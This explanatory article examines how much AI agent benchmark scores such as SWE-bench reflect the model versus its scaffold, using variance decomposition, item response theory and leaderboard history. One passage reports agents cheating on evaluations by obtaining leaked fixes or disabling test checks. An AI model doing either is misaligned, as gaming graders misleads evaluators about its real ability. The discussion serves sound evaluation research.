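# Do benchmark leaderboards reward elicitation tricks more than model ability?

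## What goes into a leaderboard score besides the model?

An AI leaderboard is a public table that compares AI models by score. The scores usually come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the results. Companies use leaderboards to choose models, and researchers and policymakers use them to track how fast the technology is advancing. Most rows are labeled with a model's name, so readers tend to assume that a higher row means a better model. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) describes ranks as shortcuts for judging which model is better.

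With exam-style benchmarks the shortcut did little harm, because the model simply received a question and returned an answer. Many current benchmarks instead set a job, such as repairing a program or booking a flight, which a model cannot do by itself because it only takes in and produces text. Other software has to run the commands it writes and return the results, and somebody has to build that software, choose its settings and pay for the computing. All of this affects the score, but people disagree about how much of a top score it explains compared with the quality of the model.

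The *model* is one particular version of the trained network alone. The *scaffold*, which many engineers call a "harness," is the software around the model that builds its prompts, gives it tools, manages its memory and controls when it stops. A model together with its scaffold and settings is a *system*. The US standards agency NIST (2026) divides AI agents in much the same way, describing them as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* concludes that anyone who tests an agent tests both parts at once. *Elicitation* is everything people do, short of retraining, to improve a model's performance: prompts, tools, the scaffold, longer reasoning and repeated attempts.

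### From a bug report to a grade

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, shows where each of these enters the score. Its tasks come from problems that users of 12 open-source Python projects reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and that human developers had already fixed. In 2024 OpenAI and the benchmark's creators released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that professional programmers had screened for fairness. The best models now solve nearly all of them.

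OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives as a good example a task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reports that the function kernS crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code uses a variable before assigning it a value. The agent receives this report and a copy of the SymPy code, and has to fix the crash.

Whoever runs the benchmark first chooses which tasks count. The research group Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they do not run reliably on its machines, and it expects the effect on scores to be negligible (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*).

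Next the scaffold assembles the prompt. Epoch's version contains the bug report, a description of the tools and the remaining budget, and an instruction to leave the project's tests alone. The instruction matters because the grader runs the original tests, so a model that fixed the bug correctly but also renamed a method could fail.

Then a loop begins. The model writes out some reasoning and a command, perhaps a search for the faulty variable. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output, and the model writes the next one. The model determines what to search for, how to interpret the crash and which line to change. The available tools depend on the scaffold. Epoch supplies a command line, a file editor and a tool for applying patches, while mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately bare scaffold, supplies only the command line. The model also has access only to the part of a run's state that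 the scaffold gives it, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. If the scaffold summarises a long session badly, it may leave out the error message, and even a better model could not then read it.

The budget limits how long the agent can work on a task. It includes *reasoning effort*, a setting for how much a model reasons when it answers, and a cap on tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Epoch allows two million tokens of new input and output per task, plus 20 million of stored text that the model rereads. When a run passes either limit, the agent must submit whatever it has. Fixing the SymPy bug won't take nearly that many tokens, but a long task might come close to a tighter cap.

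The serving provider, the company whose computers run the model, can also affect the score. In a newsletter essay on why benchmarking is hard, Epoch AI lists providers that cut answers short or time out, and one case in which the reasoning-effort setting never reached the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that some providers swap the network behind an unchanged name, and that resellers may serve versions compressed to different degrees under one label. The model name on a leaderboard may therefore not identify exactly which version was tested.

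The evaluation runs inside a test environment, usually a sealed container with the right software installed. If a component is missing, a correct repair can fail. Epoch cuts off the network and deletes every later entry in the project's history, because those entries contain the human fix and would give away the answer.

Finally, the grader applies the agent's patch to the code and runs tests that the agent never saw. Some of these tests failed before the human fix and must now pass. In the SymPy task, one checks that kernS turns the troublesome input into the right expression. Other tests already passed and must still pass, to check that the patch broke nothing else. As *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains, a partial fix scores the same as no patch. The tests can also be wrong. In one task from the original benchmark, a user complained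 that a library ignored a certain option, and the hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible and screened the benchmark to remove others like it.

A leaderboard score is usually *pass@1*, the share of tasks solved when each attempt counts on its own. Under pass@5, a task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, which raises the score without any change to the model. A scaffold that drafts five patches, tests them itself and submits one still gets a pass@1 score, because the grader receives only one patch. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, reports that most papers compute pass@1 from one run per task, so luck also affects the score.

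### Who makes the choices

Leaderboards differ mainly in who controls these settings. Some are open, such as SWE-bench's full leaderboard, which accepts any system, from simple loops to complex setups that generate several solutions and review them. Entrants choose the scaffold and the budget. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) points out that a model and a scaffold jointly produce every such entry, though the table doesn't show how much each contributed. The *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* is also open. It is run by ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds puzzle-like reasoning benchmarks, and requires general-purpose, reproducible methods, but entrants report most of the scores themselves and ARC Prize rarely checks them.

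Other leaderboards use a *locked scaffold*, meaning that a third party runs every model through the same one. SWE-bench has a separate table for results from mini-SWE-agent, whose maintainers say they do not tune it for higher scores. The testing company Vals AI also uses mini-SWE-agent. Locking makes rows comparable, but scaffolds change between versions. According to SWE-bench, results from the first and second major releases of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable, and when Epoch upgraded its own scaffold, environment and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly. A single scaffold can also suit one model better than another, and locking does not remove this *interaction*.

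Developers also publish their own scores when they release a model, and comparison tables often list these scores side by side. Each developer chooses the whole setup for its own tests, and may use its *native scaffold*, the one it builds for its own models, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Two developers' scores listed under the same benchmark name can therefore differ in scaffold, effort and even the set of tasks.

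Some leaderboards rank models by human preference votes rather than a hidden test. Chatbot Arena, which a Berkeley-led group of researchers launched in 2023, set the pattern. A person types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and a statistical model turns many such votes into a ranking. The ranking reflects what voters like, so a polished answer can beat a more accurate one.

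### Three quantities under one heading

Readers want different things from a leaderboard. A researcher may want to know how well the model performs under fixed conditions, compared with other models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) defines this as the part of a model's performance that should persist across new tasks, benchmarks and scaffolds similar to those already tried. Someone worried about misuse wants to know the best result anyone can get from the model. The natural measure of this is the *best-system score*, the highest valid score under any scaffold and budget. A company buying a coding assistant wants to know how well the product performs as deployed, with its ordinary scaffold and safeguards, at a price the company would pay.

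Comparing models fairly and measuring the best each can do require different test conditions. A fair comparison gives every model the same prompt and tools, even models they suit badly. But a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what that model could do with a suitable one, as *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. This guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, advises keeping the marking identical in every case and letting the purpose of the test determine how far to standardise the rest. Tailoring the setup to each model gets closer to the best it can do, but the scores then also reflect the skill and patience of whoever did the tailoring. A buyer also learns little from a record score that took a budget nobody would spend on a routine bug.

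Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard lists OpenAI's GPT 5.5 at 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent, a bare scaffold, and at 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's own product. The mini-SWE-agent runs took about seven minutes per task, compared with under two for Codex, and cost about twice as much. The higher score is more suitable for comparing GPT 5.5 with other models on the same scaffold, while the lower one is closer to what a Codex user would get. Neither is necessarily the highest score GPT 5.5 can achieve. The gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the scaffold alone, because the model also worked much longer with mini-SWE-agent.

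Zhang and colleagues also count three readings of a single score, though not quite the same ones: a property of the model, a sign of the field's progress, and a property of the agent that somebody will deploy. They argue that only the last is well defined. That seems too strict. A ranking under a locked scaffold is also well defined as long as the scaffold is named, and they accept this when they recommend locked scaffolds as one valid way to compare models. Without the scaffold's name, the ranking becomes unclear. ARC Prize avoids this problem on its newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. Under its *Official Testing Policy*, it may test a model both with a minimal scaffold that is the same for all models and with one that uses the provider's own memory features, and it publishes the results separately because they "answer different evaluation questions".

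### What counts as a trick

The phrase "elicitation tricks" runs together three ways of raising a score, and only some of them deserve the suspicion it carries.

General elicitation brings out ability that the model already has. With a command line, the agent in the SymPy task can reproduce the crash before it edits anything, which makes a correct fix more likely. This isn't cheating, because the model still has to find the fault, the same hidden tests mark the patch, and the command line would help just as much with any other code. A human programmer who had to work from a printout would also perform below her true level. For safety testing, leaving elicitation out is the bigger error. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, warns that evaluators would then underestimate what skilled or malicious users could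 get out of a model. Readers can, however, wrongly credit the model with a gain that came from its scaffold. The boundary between model and scaffold also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons step by step before it answers, began as a technique that outside researchers wrapped around GPT-3, and that OpenAI later built it into a model, o1.

*Benchmark-specific engineering* means changes tuned to one benchmark that may not help on other tasks of the same kind. Suppose a scaffold builder studies which SWE-bench tasks the agent fails, then adds hints about how SymPy's tests usually phrase the errors they expect. The extra patches that pass are real repairs, but the hints would not help the agent fix a bank's payment software. This kind of tuning is easy on public benchmarks because anyone can download the tests that are hidden from the agent.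 The International Network advises developers to adjust prompts and settings on one set of tasks and report results on another, and it ranks failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. ARC Prize excludes scaffolds built for its tasks from the official ARC-AGI-3 table. The Decoder summarises the reasoning as being that the benchmark should measure the model's intelligence, without the intelligence that people put into a task-specific system.

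*Invalid gains* are score increases that don't reflect better performance on the task. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Hamin and Edelman divide the cheating they found into two types. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that reveals the answer, for instance by installing a newer version of the code that already contains the fix. In grader gaming, it exploits a flaw in the grading, for instance by disabling the checks inside a test. Answers can also leak during training, since SWE-bench tasks come from public web pages that the training data probably includes. Because this kind of gain is in the model itself, a locked scaffold doesn't remove it.

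The same feature can be a legitimate aid on one task and inflate the score on another. Programmers often look things up online, so it is reasonable for a coding agent to do the same, but on SWE-bench a search can turn up the finished repair. The most direct way to tell these cases apart is to run the system on new tasks of the same kind, where general elicitation still helps but leaked answers and narrow tuning do not. Gaming the grader can still work if the new tasks have the same grading flaw, so someone has to read what the agent did to catch it.

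## How can a score be divided between the model and the scaffold?

No method can divide a single score, such as GPT 5.5's 82.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, between the model and the scaffold. On a coding benchmark, either one would score zero without the other, so asking how much of the score comes from the model is like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. But if one system beats another by 20 points, it makes sense to ask how much of the gap would remain if both used the same scaffold, or the same model.

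Researchers can divide a score between the model and the scaffold by running every model in every scaffold, by estimating separate abilities for models and scaffolds from task results on several leaderboards, or by running a regression on scores others have published.

### The complete grid

The cleanest way to divide a score is to test every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) did this for nearly every combination of twelve models and five scaffolds. Four of its scores are enough to show the arithmetic. They are pass@1 percentages for Meta's Muse Wonder Full and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each tested in two scaffolds, Claude Code and Pi.

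| | Claude Code | Pi | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full | 38.1 | 56.0 | 47.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.4 | 65.3 | 60.35 |
| Mean | 46.75 | 60.65 | 53.70 |

Every score in such a grid is the sum of five parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run-to-run noise

The overall mean here is 53.7. A model's effect is its average score minus that mean, which gives +6.65 for GPT-6 Astra and −6.65 for Muse Wonder Full. The scaffold effects, calculated the same way, are +6.95 for Pi and −6.95 for Claude Code. If these effects added up, Muse Wonder Full would score 40.1 in Claude Code. It scored 38.1, and the two-point difference is the interaction between model and scaffold. It arises because Muse Wonder Full gains 17.9 points from moving to Pi, while GPT-6 Astra gains only 9.9.

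Noise is the difference between one run and the average of repeated runs of the same system. To separate it from the interaction between model and scaffold, researchers have to repeat the runs and keep the score from each one. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, ran every model-scaffold pair three times and reports the noise separately. Koc and colleagues also repeated their runs, but they divide up only the average score for each pair, so the part they label interaction includes some noise.

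To turn effects into shares, researchers square each part, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel, and add up the squares over all the runs. In a complete grid, the sums of squares for the model, the scaffold, the interaction and the noise add up exactly to the total. The cross products drop out because the model effects sum to zero, as do the scaffold effects and the interactions along every row and column. For the four scores above, the sums of squares are 176.9 for the model, 193.2 for the scaffold and 16.0 for the interaction, for a total of 386.1. The model's share is therefore 46%, the scaffold's is 50% and the interaction's is 4%.

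This addition works neatly only when every model has run in every scaffold, because otherwise the averages cover different mixtures of systems. One ShellBench model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did not run in one of the five scaffolds, so Koc and colleagues leave it out of their division.

A grid can also show whether scores vary more across scaffolds with the model fixed or across models with the scaffold fixed. Zhang and colleagues proposed two measures to compare these. Scaffold variance is the variance of one model's scores across scaffolds, averaged over the models. Model variance is the variance of scores across models within one scaffold, averaged over the scaffolds.

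Wang and colleagues prove that, in a complete grid, average scaffold variance exceeds average model variance exactly when the scaffold's main effect, measured by its sum of squares, exceeds the model's. Even a strong interaction between model and scaffold therefore can't change which average is larger.

The proof is short. Take one model and compare its score in some scaffold with its own average. The model effect is the same in every scaffold, so it disappears, and the difference is the scaffold effect plus the interaction for that pair. Now square this difference and average it over the grid. The result contains the squared scaffold effects, the squared interactions and a cross term that multiplies the two. For any one scaffold, the interactions sum to zero across the models, so the cross term is zero. The same argument works with the roles reversed. With N runs in the grid, this gives:

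average scaffold variance = (SS scaffold + SS interaction) / N

average model variance = (SS model + SS interaction) / N

Subtracting one line from the other removes the interaction. In the four-score example, the two averages are 52.3 and 48.2, so the scaffold is slightly ahead.

The interaction cancels out of the difference but stays in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, pulling it toward one. Zhang and colleagues therefore report a ratio of only 7.80 for a grid of three models and three scaffold configurations, although the sums of squares calculated from their published scores put the scaffold's main effect at about 30 times the model's. The ratio is also a poor test of their thesis that the scaffold and the interaction together outweigh the model. Because the denominator includes the interaction as well as the model, a grid could satisfy that thesis and still have a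 ratio below one.

### Abilities estimated from several leaderboards

A complete grid, with every model run in every scaffold, is expensive. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one run through SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500. At that price, running five models in five scaffolds three times each would cost at least $26,000. Public leaderboards hold many results, but different leaderboards rarely cover the same systems, so their scores don't fit into one grid.

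Ge and colleagues join them with item response theory, a statistical method that test makers use for exams such as the SAT. It places the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question on a single scale, and the distance between the two determines the chance of a correct answer. In their version the test-taker is a system, and its ability is the sum of two parts:

probability of success = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − difficulty)

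Here θ_model and θ_scaffold are the two abilities, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. When the combined ability equals the difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. A combined ability one unit above the difficulty gives 73%, and two units above gives 88%. The units are *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure.

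Splitting each system's ability into a model part and a scaffold part connects leaderboards that have no system in common. Suppose one leaderboard tests models A and B in the same scaffold, which reveals the gap between the two models. A second leaderboard, with different tasks, tests A in scaffold Y and B in scaffold Z. Subtracting the gap between A and B from the gap on the second leaderboard leaves the difference between Y and Z. This only works if A leads B by the same amount in every scaffold and on every kind of task.

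Ge and colleagues checked the results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its makers ran all the models in one scaffold, Terminus 2, and outsiders submitted the same models in other scaffolds. Ge and colleagues estimated the models' abilities once from the Terminus 2 runs alone and once from all the runs using the additive formula. The two sets of estimates correlated at r = 0.974, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

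The check is encouraging but not very strict. The full data had 38 models in 112 combinations, or about three scaffolds per model, and one of the three was usually Terminus 2, so the two estimates rely on much of the same data. Ge and colleagues add that with so few scaffolds per model, the additive formula hardly constrains the result. A correlation across 38 models of very unequal strength can also be high even if the top five are in the wrong order.

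They also predicted task results for systems whose model and scaffold each appeared in the data, but never together. They scored the predictions by how often a success received a higher predicted probability than a failure, so guessing would earn 0.5 and perfect ordering 1. On SWE-bench Verified, the additive formula scored 0.930, compared with 0.852 for a baseline that used only the share of other systems that had solved each task.

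It is weaker evidence that models and scaffolds contribute independently. In a related test, Ge and colleagues replaced the sum of the two abilities with whichever was larger, and the figure fell only from 0.939 to 0.937. A test that changes so little when the weaker ability is ignored is not sensitive enough to rule out interactions.

The additive formula leaves out any special fit between a model and a scaffold. Ge and colleagues warn that their assumption of independence may fail as developers train more models alongside specialized scaffolds. Such training could make a developer's own scaffold suit its models best.

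The additive formula also leaves out the fit between scaffolds and tasks. Under the formula, two scaffolds of equal ability give the model the same chance of success on every task. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode on *CORE-Bench*, a benchmark on reproducing published research, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Luck would produce some differences even between two runs in the same scaffold. But scaffolds also changed how the model worked. Its rate of reading images was 62% in CORE-Agent and 3% in another scaffold, Claude Code.

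The estimates of scaffold ability are less reliable than those of model ability. Of the 72 scaffolds in the combined data, 46 appear only once, so their estimates also reflect anything unusual about that one entry, including luck, a generous budget or a good match with the model. Claude Code ranks 65th, which seems oddly low for such a popular product. Its rank depends on Terminal-Bench alone, where Claude Opus 4.5 did better in several rival scaffolds.

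*Agent Evaluation Reliability* gives a formula for the log-odds of success with terms for the task, the model, the scaffold and each pairing of the three. If every model runs in the same scaffold, the scaffold's main effect shifts them all equally and leaves their ranking unchanged, but the pairing of model and scaffold can change it. A buyer choosing a whole system needs to know both the main effect and the pairing. Estimating the extra terms takes more data, and each of the nine leaderboard benchmarks in the study has only two or three scaffolds, too few to say much about how scaffolds in general vary.

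### Regression on published scores

A regression can estimate the split from existing scores. *Coding Agents Have Converged* fits one effect per model and one per scaffold to public SWE-bench entries. Only 20 model-scaffold pairs, covering 10 scaffolds and 7 models, overlap enough to be compared with one another. The fitted effects span 37.6 points across scaffolds and 47.9 across models, and together they account for 98.9% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.989).

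That figure does not prove that model and scaffold effects simply add up, because the formula has 16 free parameters to fit 20 scores. Even random scores would give an R² of about 0.79 on average. Six of the nine interactions that the same paper tests are statistically significant, and in one of them the ranking of two scaffolds reverses when the model changes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o. The paper warns against reading the two spans as causal effects or as shares of the variance.

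Teams choose which model to use, how much work to put into tuning, and when to submit, so models aren't assigned to scaffolds at random. If a skilled team pairs a new model with a scaffold built around it, a regression can't separate the scaffold's quality from the team's effort.

Scaffolds can also change over time while keeping the same name. The scaffold epam-ai-run is listed three times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at different dates, and solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. A regression with one effect for that scaffold averages the three versions. If later versions of a scaffold also tend to run newer models, part of the scaffold's improvement can be attributed to the models.

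Gundlach, Brown and colleagues faced a related problem when they reanalyzed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers several agent benchmarks. Most of its scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, so a scaffold could look strong simply because its benchmark was easy. They first fitted the log-odds of the scores using only the benchmark and the logarithm of the price. This gave an adjusted R², which penalizes extra parameters, of 0.519. Adding the scaffolds to this fit improved it more than adding the models instead.

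Entering the benchmark first removes its average difficulty, but the comparison between models and scaffolds is still uneven. A scaffold that ran on one benchmark has an effect fitted to that benchmark alone, while a model that ran on eight has a single effect fitted to all eight, which leaves much of its performance unexplained if it is good at science code and bad at web browsing. Some comparisons also rest on very little data. On the programming-contest benchmark USACO, the data in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* contain 13 models and two scaffolds but only 14 pairs, so only one model ran in both scaffolds.

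Controlling for price also changes the question. A scaffold that raises accuracy by making many more calls to the model loses some of its advantage when systems are compared at equal cost. This comparison may be what a buyer wants, but it is less useful for estimating the highest score a model can reach.

### Why the shares don't compare across studies

Even with perfect data, there is no single correct way to divide a score gain between the model and the scaffold, because the split can depend on which one changes first. Suppose someone using Muse Wonder Full in Claude Code switches to GPT-6 Astra in Pi, and the score rises 27.2 points, from 38.1 to 65.3. If the model changes first, the score goes to 55.4, so the model accounts for 17.3 points and the scaffold for 9.9. If the scaffold changes first, the score goes to 56.0, so the scaffold accounts for 17.9 points and the model for 9.3.

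Both calculations are right. The model produced 64% of the gain under one, and the scaffold produced 66% under the other. Averaging the two orders gives 13.3 points to the model and 13.9 to the scaffold. This average, known in game theory as the Shapley value, is a sensible convention and matches the gaps between the averages in the grid. But no further measurement could show how to divide the eight points that depend on the order.

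Gundlach and colleagues report that order made little difference in their regression. But their formula had no interaction between models and scaffolds, so order could matter only to the extent that certain models tended to appear with certain scaffolds.

The choice of systems matters at least as much. With Hermes, another ShellBench scaffold, in place of Pi, Muse Wonder Full scores 44.6 and GPT-6 Astra 64.7. The total rise is almost the same, at 26.6 points, but the model's average contribution is 18.7 points, or 70% of the rise instead of 49%. The model accounts for 95.7% of the variance across the whole ShellBench grid, but only 65.6% when the grid is limited to the five best models. Adding weak models to a study makes the choice of model look more important, and adding a crude scaffold does the same for the choice of scaffold.

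This helps explain the ratio of 7.80 that Zhang and colleagues found. They picked three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, then ran them in configurations ranging from a minimal scaffold to one with self-checking and error recovery. Their design is useful for choosing among near-equal models, but it can't show how much models have contributed to progress over several years. They also acknowledge that scaffold variance depends on which scaffolds a study samples, and there is no standard for choosing them.

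Shares also depend on the scale. The four ShellBench scores all lie near the middle of the range, where the model's average part is 49% of the rise in both points and log-odds. Closer to 0% or 100%, the two scales can give different results. For example, a scaffold that adds exactly one unit of log-odds to every model would lift a model at 50% to 73%, but a model at 90% only to 96%. The scaffold seems to help the weaker model almost four times as much in points, which looks like a strong interaction even though there is none in log-odds.

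The choice of scale can therefore determine whether a hypothesis looks true. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a study on a benchmark for general assistants, starts by predicting that scaffold gaps will be smaller for frontier models than for mid-tier ones. A smaller gap in points could simply mean that the frontier models had less room to improve. Log-odds correct for this but are harder to interpret, and a company paying for finished tasks will reasonably care about points.

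Finally, studies differ in what they count as the total variance. In a grid like the one above, each score is an average over the tasks, so differences in task difficulty don't count toward the total. A study that analyzes individual attempts, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* does, includes both those differences and the luck of each attempt. Suppose that, in log-odds, the variance is 0.3 between models, 0.1 between scaffolds, 4 between tasks and 3.3 from chance. The model then accounts for 75% of the variance due to models and scaffolds, but only 4% of the whole. If scaffolds explain only 2% of the variance in such a study, they may still matter as much as models, whose share could be just as low.

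The underlying scores transfer between studies more easily than the shares do. GPT-6 Astra gains 9.9 points on ShellBench when the scaffold changes from Claude Code to Pi, whichever other models are in the study. Anyone with the full grid of scores can also recompute the shares for the models and scale that matter to them.

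## What drove the SWE-bench records, new models or new scaffolds?

When researchers at Princeton University released SWE-bench in October 2023, models could hardly do the tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, GPT-3.5 solved 0.33% and Claude 2 solved 3%. The group's SWE-agent is a scaffold with special tools for viewing, searching and editing files. It solved 12.47% of the full benchmark in March 2024, according to SWE-bench's own list of milestones. The best entry on SWE-bench Verified reached 76.8% in August 2025, and Claude Opus 5 reached 97% in 2026.

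Many pairs of published scores differ mainly in the model or mainly in the scaffold, and comparing them shows roughly what drove the rise. The evidence is incomplete because nobody ran all of these models in all of these scaffolds.

### Who entered and what they disclosed

Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, classified all 133 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard up to September 18, 2025. Companies submitted 74 of them, academic groups 42 and mixed teams 13. Companies with fewer than 50 employees submitted 33, and large publicly traded ones such as Amazon and Google submitted 25.

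Entrants didn't have to explain how they got their scores. Eighteen of the 133 entries don't name the model, and 51 use closed-source scaffolds. The software company EPAM set the 76.8% record with a closed scaffold, so outsiders can't test an older model in it. In *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2026), a longer companion study, Martinez and Franch defend the loose rules because they let companies show what their technology can do without giving away trade secrets. They also found that no single architecture was consistently at the top. The strong entries ranged from fixed pipelines to teams of agents.

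As Martinez and Franch point out, a team can try several models and submit only its best result, so the leaderboard can hide how much a scaffold's score varies from model to model. The Princeton group was more open, entering its bare scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, with 21 different models.

### Changing one part at a time

Of the 133 entries, 94 name a single model. Martinez and Franch group the entries by model, which gives a first indication of how much scores vary when the model stays the same.

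| Model used alone | Entries | Median score (%) | Highest score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 51.6 | 62.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 | 62.4 | 66.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 10 | 71.0 | 76.8 |

The median Claude 3.5 Sonnet entry scored 51.6%, which is 25.2 points below the 76.8% record EPAM set with Claude 4 Sonnet. If the model changes first, the median rises 19.4 points to 71%, and moving from the median to the best Claude 4 Sonnet entry adds the other 5.8. If the scaffold changes first, the best scaffold adds 11.2 points to the Claude 3.5 Sonnet median, and the newer model adds the other 14. Averaging the two orders attributes 16.7 points, or about two-thirds of the gap, to the model and 8.5 to the scaffold.

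This split is rough because comparing medians doesn't hold the scaffold constant. Teams that used Claude 4 Sonnet in the summer of 2025 had up to a year more experience than the first teams to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their typical scaffold was probably better. The calculation counts that improvement as a gain from the model.

There is also an error in the other direction, because Martinez and Franch didn't separate minor versions of a model. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, so some of the spread that looks like scaffold quality may come from the model. A few labels are also doubtful. One row lists GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, at 64.6%, level with the best entry for OpenAI's much stronger o1.

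The scaffold played a larger role in EPAM's own results. Across the three versions already mentioned, epam-ai-run's score with Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose 23.2 points, from 39.6% to 62.8%. Switching to Claude 4 Sonnet, together with any further work on the scaffold, added only 14 more. However, EPAM's first entry scored 12 points below the median for its model, so about half of the 23.2-point gain came from catching up with other teams.

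Scaffolds also seem to have made up for an older model on SWE-bench Lite. The best entry labeled GPT-4 solved 48.67% of the tasks, slightly more than the 48.33% solved by the best entry that used only Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The GPT-4 label may include later versions, but half of the eight GPT-4 entries scored about 25% or less, so the choice of system mattered a great deal.

Over a longer period, new models raised scores far more than new scaffolds did. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, solved 23% of the Verified tasks in SWE-agent and 33.2% in Agentless, a scaffold that takes the model through a fixed sequence of steps. In July 2025, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 65% in mini-SWE-agent, which its makers advertised as 100 lines of Python. The 100 lines are the core loop, and *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*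 (Willison, 2026) puts the full software at about 9,000 lines.

The path from GPT-4o in SWE-agent to the EPAM record then has two steps:

- from 23% to 65%, a rise of 42 points, with a much newer model and a simpler scaffold
- from 65% to 76.8%, a rise of 11.8 points, with the same model and a more elaborate scaffold

If the simpler scaffold didn't help, the newer model accounts for at least 78% of the total. The simpler scaffold seems unlikely to have helped GPT-4o, since Brand and Denain report that SWE-agent's special tools worked better than ordinary shell commands, but nobody tested GPT-4o in mini-SWE-agent in these comparisons.

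The last 11.8 points still matter, because they represent 59 more tasks solved and a third fewer failures. Anthropic's own setup had already achieved much of that gain, scoring 72.7% with Claude 4 Sonnet, according to Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*. EPAM scored about four points higher.

Better scaffolds raised earlier models' scores by a similar amount. GPT-4o gained 10.2 points from moving to Agentless, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 7.9 from a custom scaffold, rising from 62.3% to 70.2%. Scaffolds added roughly ten points to each of these models, while improvements in the models themselves added about forty.

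Brand and Denain reached a different conclusion in June 2025, that scaffolds matter as much as models. Their biggest example is DeepSeek R1-0528, which solved 33% of the tasks in Epoch AI's scaffold but 57.6% with Agentless, according to DeepSeek. But they also found that some models often couldn't call the tools in Epoch's scaffold, and each such failure counted as an unsolved task. If DeepSeek R1 was one of those models, much of the 24.6-point gap reflects a bad match between one model and one scaffold. The gap would then be a good reason to distrust the 33%, but weak evidence of how much scaffolds contributed to the records, which came from systems whose tools worked.

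Some of the 42 points attributed to models may have come originally from scaffold design. Early scaffolds had to guide a model through searching, editing and testing. Developers later trained their models to work this way, and Brand and Denain note that developers optimize for some scaffolds more than others. By mid-2025 a model could manage with a plain command line, so the gain is now attributed to the model, although scaffold builders may have shown developers what to train.

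Within one generation of models, scaffolds had more influence than models on who ranked first. Anthropic's entry for Claude 4 Opus reached 73.2%. The startup Refact.ai followed with 74.4% in June 2025, ByteDance with 75.2% and EPAM with 76.8%, all using Claude 4 models alone or in combination. The total gain was 3.6 points, or 18 tasks. Each step was only four to eight tasks, small enough that luck could have decided it.

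Several of the top entries combined models from different companies, which makes it even harder to separate the models' contribution from the scaffold's. ByteDance's system used three Claude models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone scored no higher than 66.4%, but a system that combined it with two OpenAI models and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 70.6%. Choosing which model drafts a patch and which one checks it is scaffold work, but the extra ability comes from the added models, so the score reflects both.

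Martinez and Franch's table shows that every system scoring 71% or higher relied on a Claude 4 model. They write that this was true of every system above 70%, but the table includes three exceptions between 70.2% and 70.6%, all combinations built around Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Such combinations could bring an older model up to the level of an ordinary Claude 4 Sonnet entry, but none reached the top of the leaderboard once Claude 4 was available.

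### One scaffold for every model

The Princeton researchers had wanted to compare models from the start, but their leaderboard had filled up with very different systems. So they added a separate table for mini-SWE-agent, called "bash-only" after the command line the scaffold uses. That table has since become the default view of SWE-bench Verified.

Even this simple scaffold has changed. Its first major version extracted the model's commands from ordinary text and, where possible, set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. From the second version on, according to SWE-bench, models send commands through tool calls and the scaffold no longer sets the temperature. A model that often garbles the format of its commands could score higher with tool calls without being better at fixing bugs.

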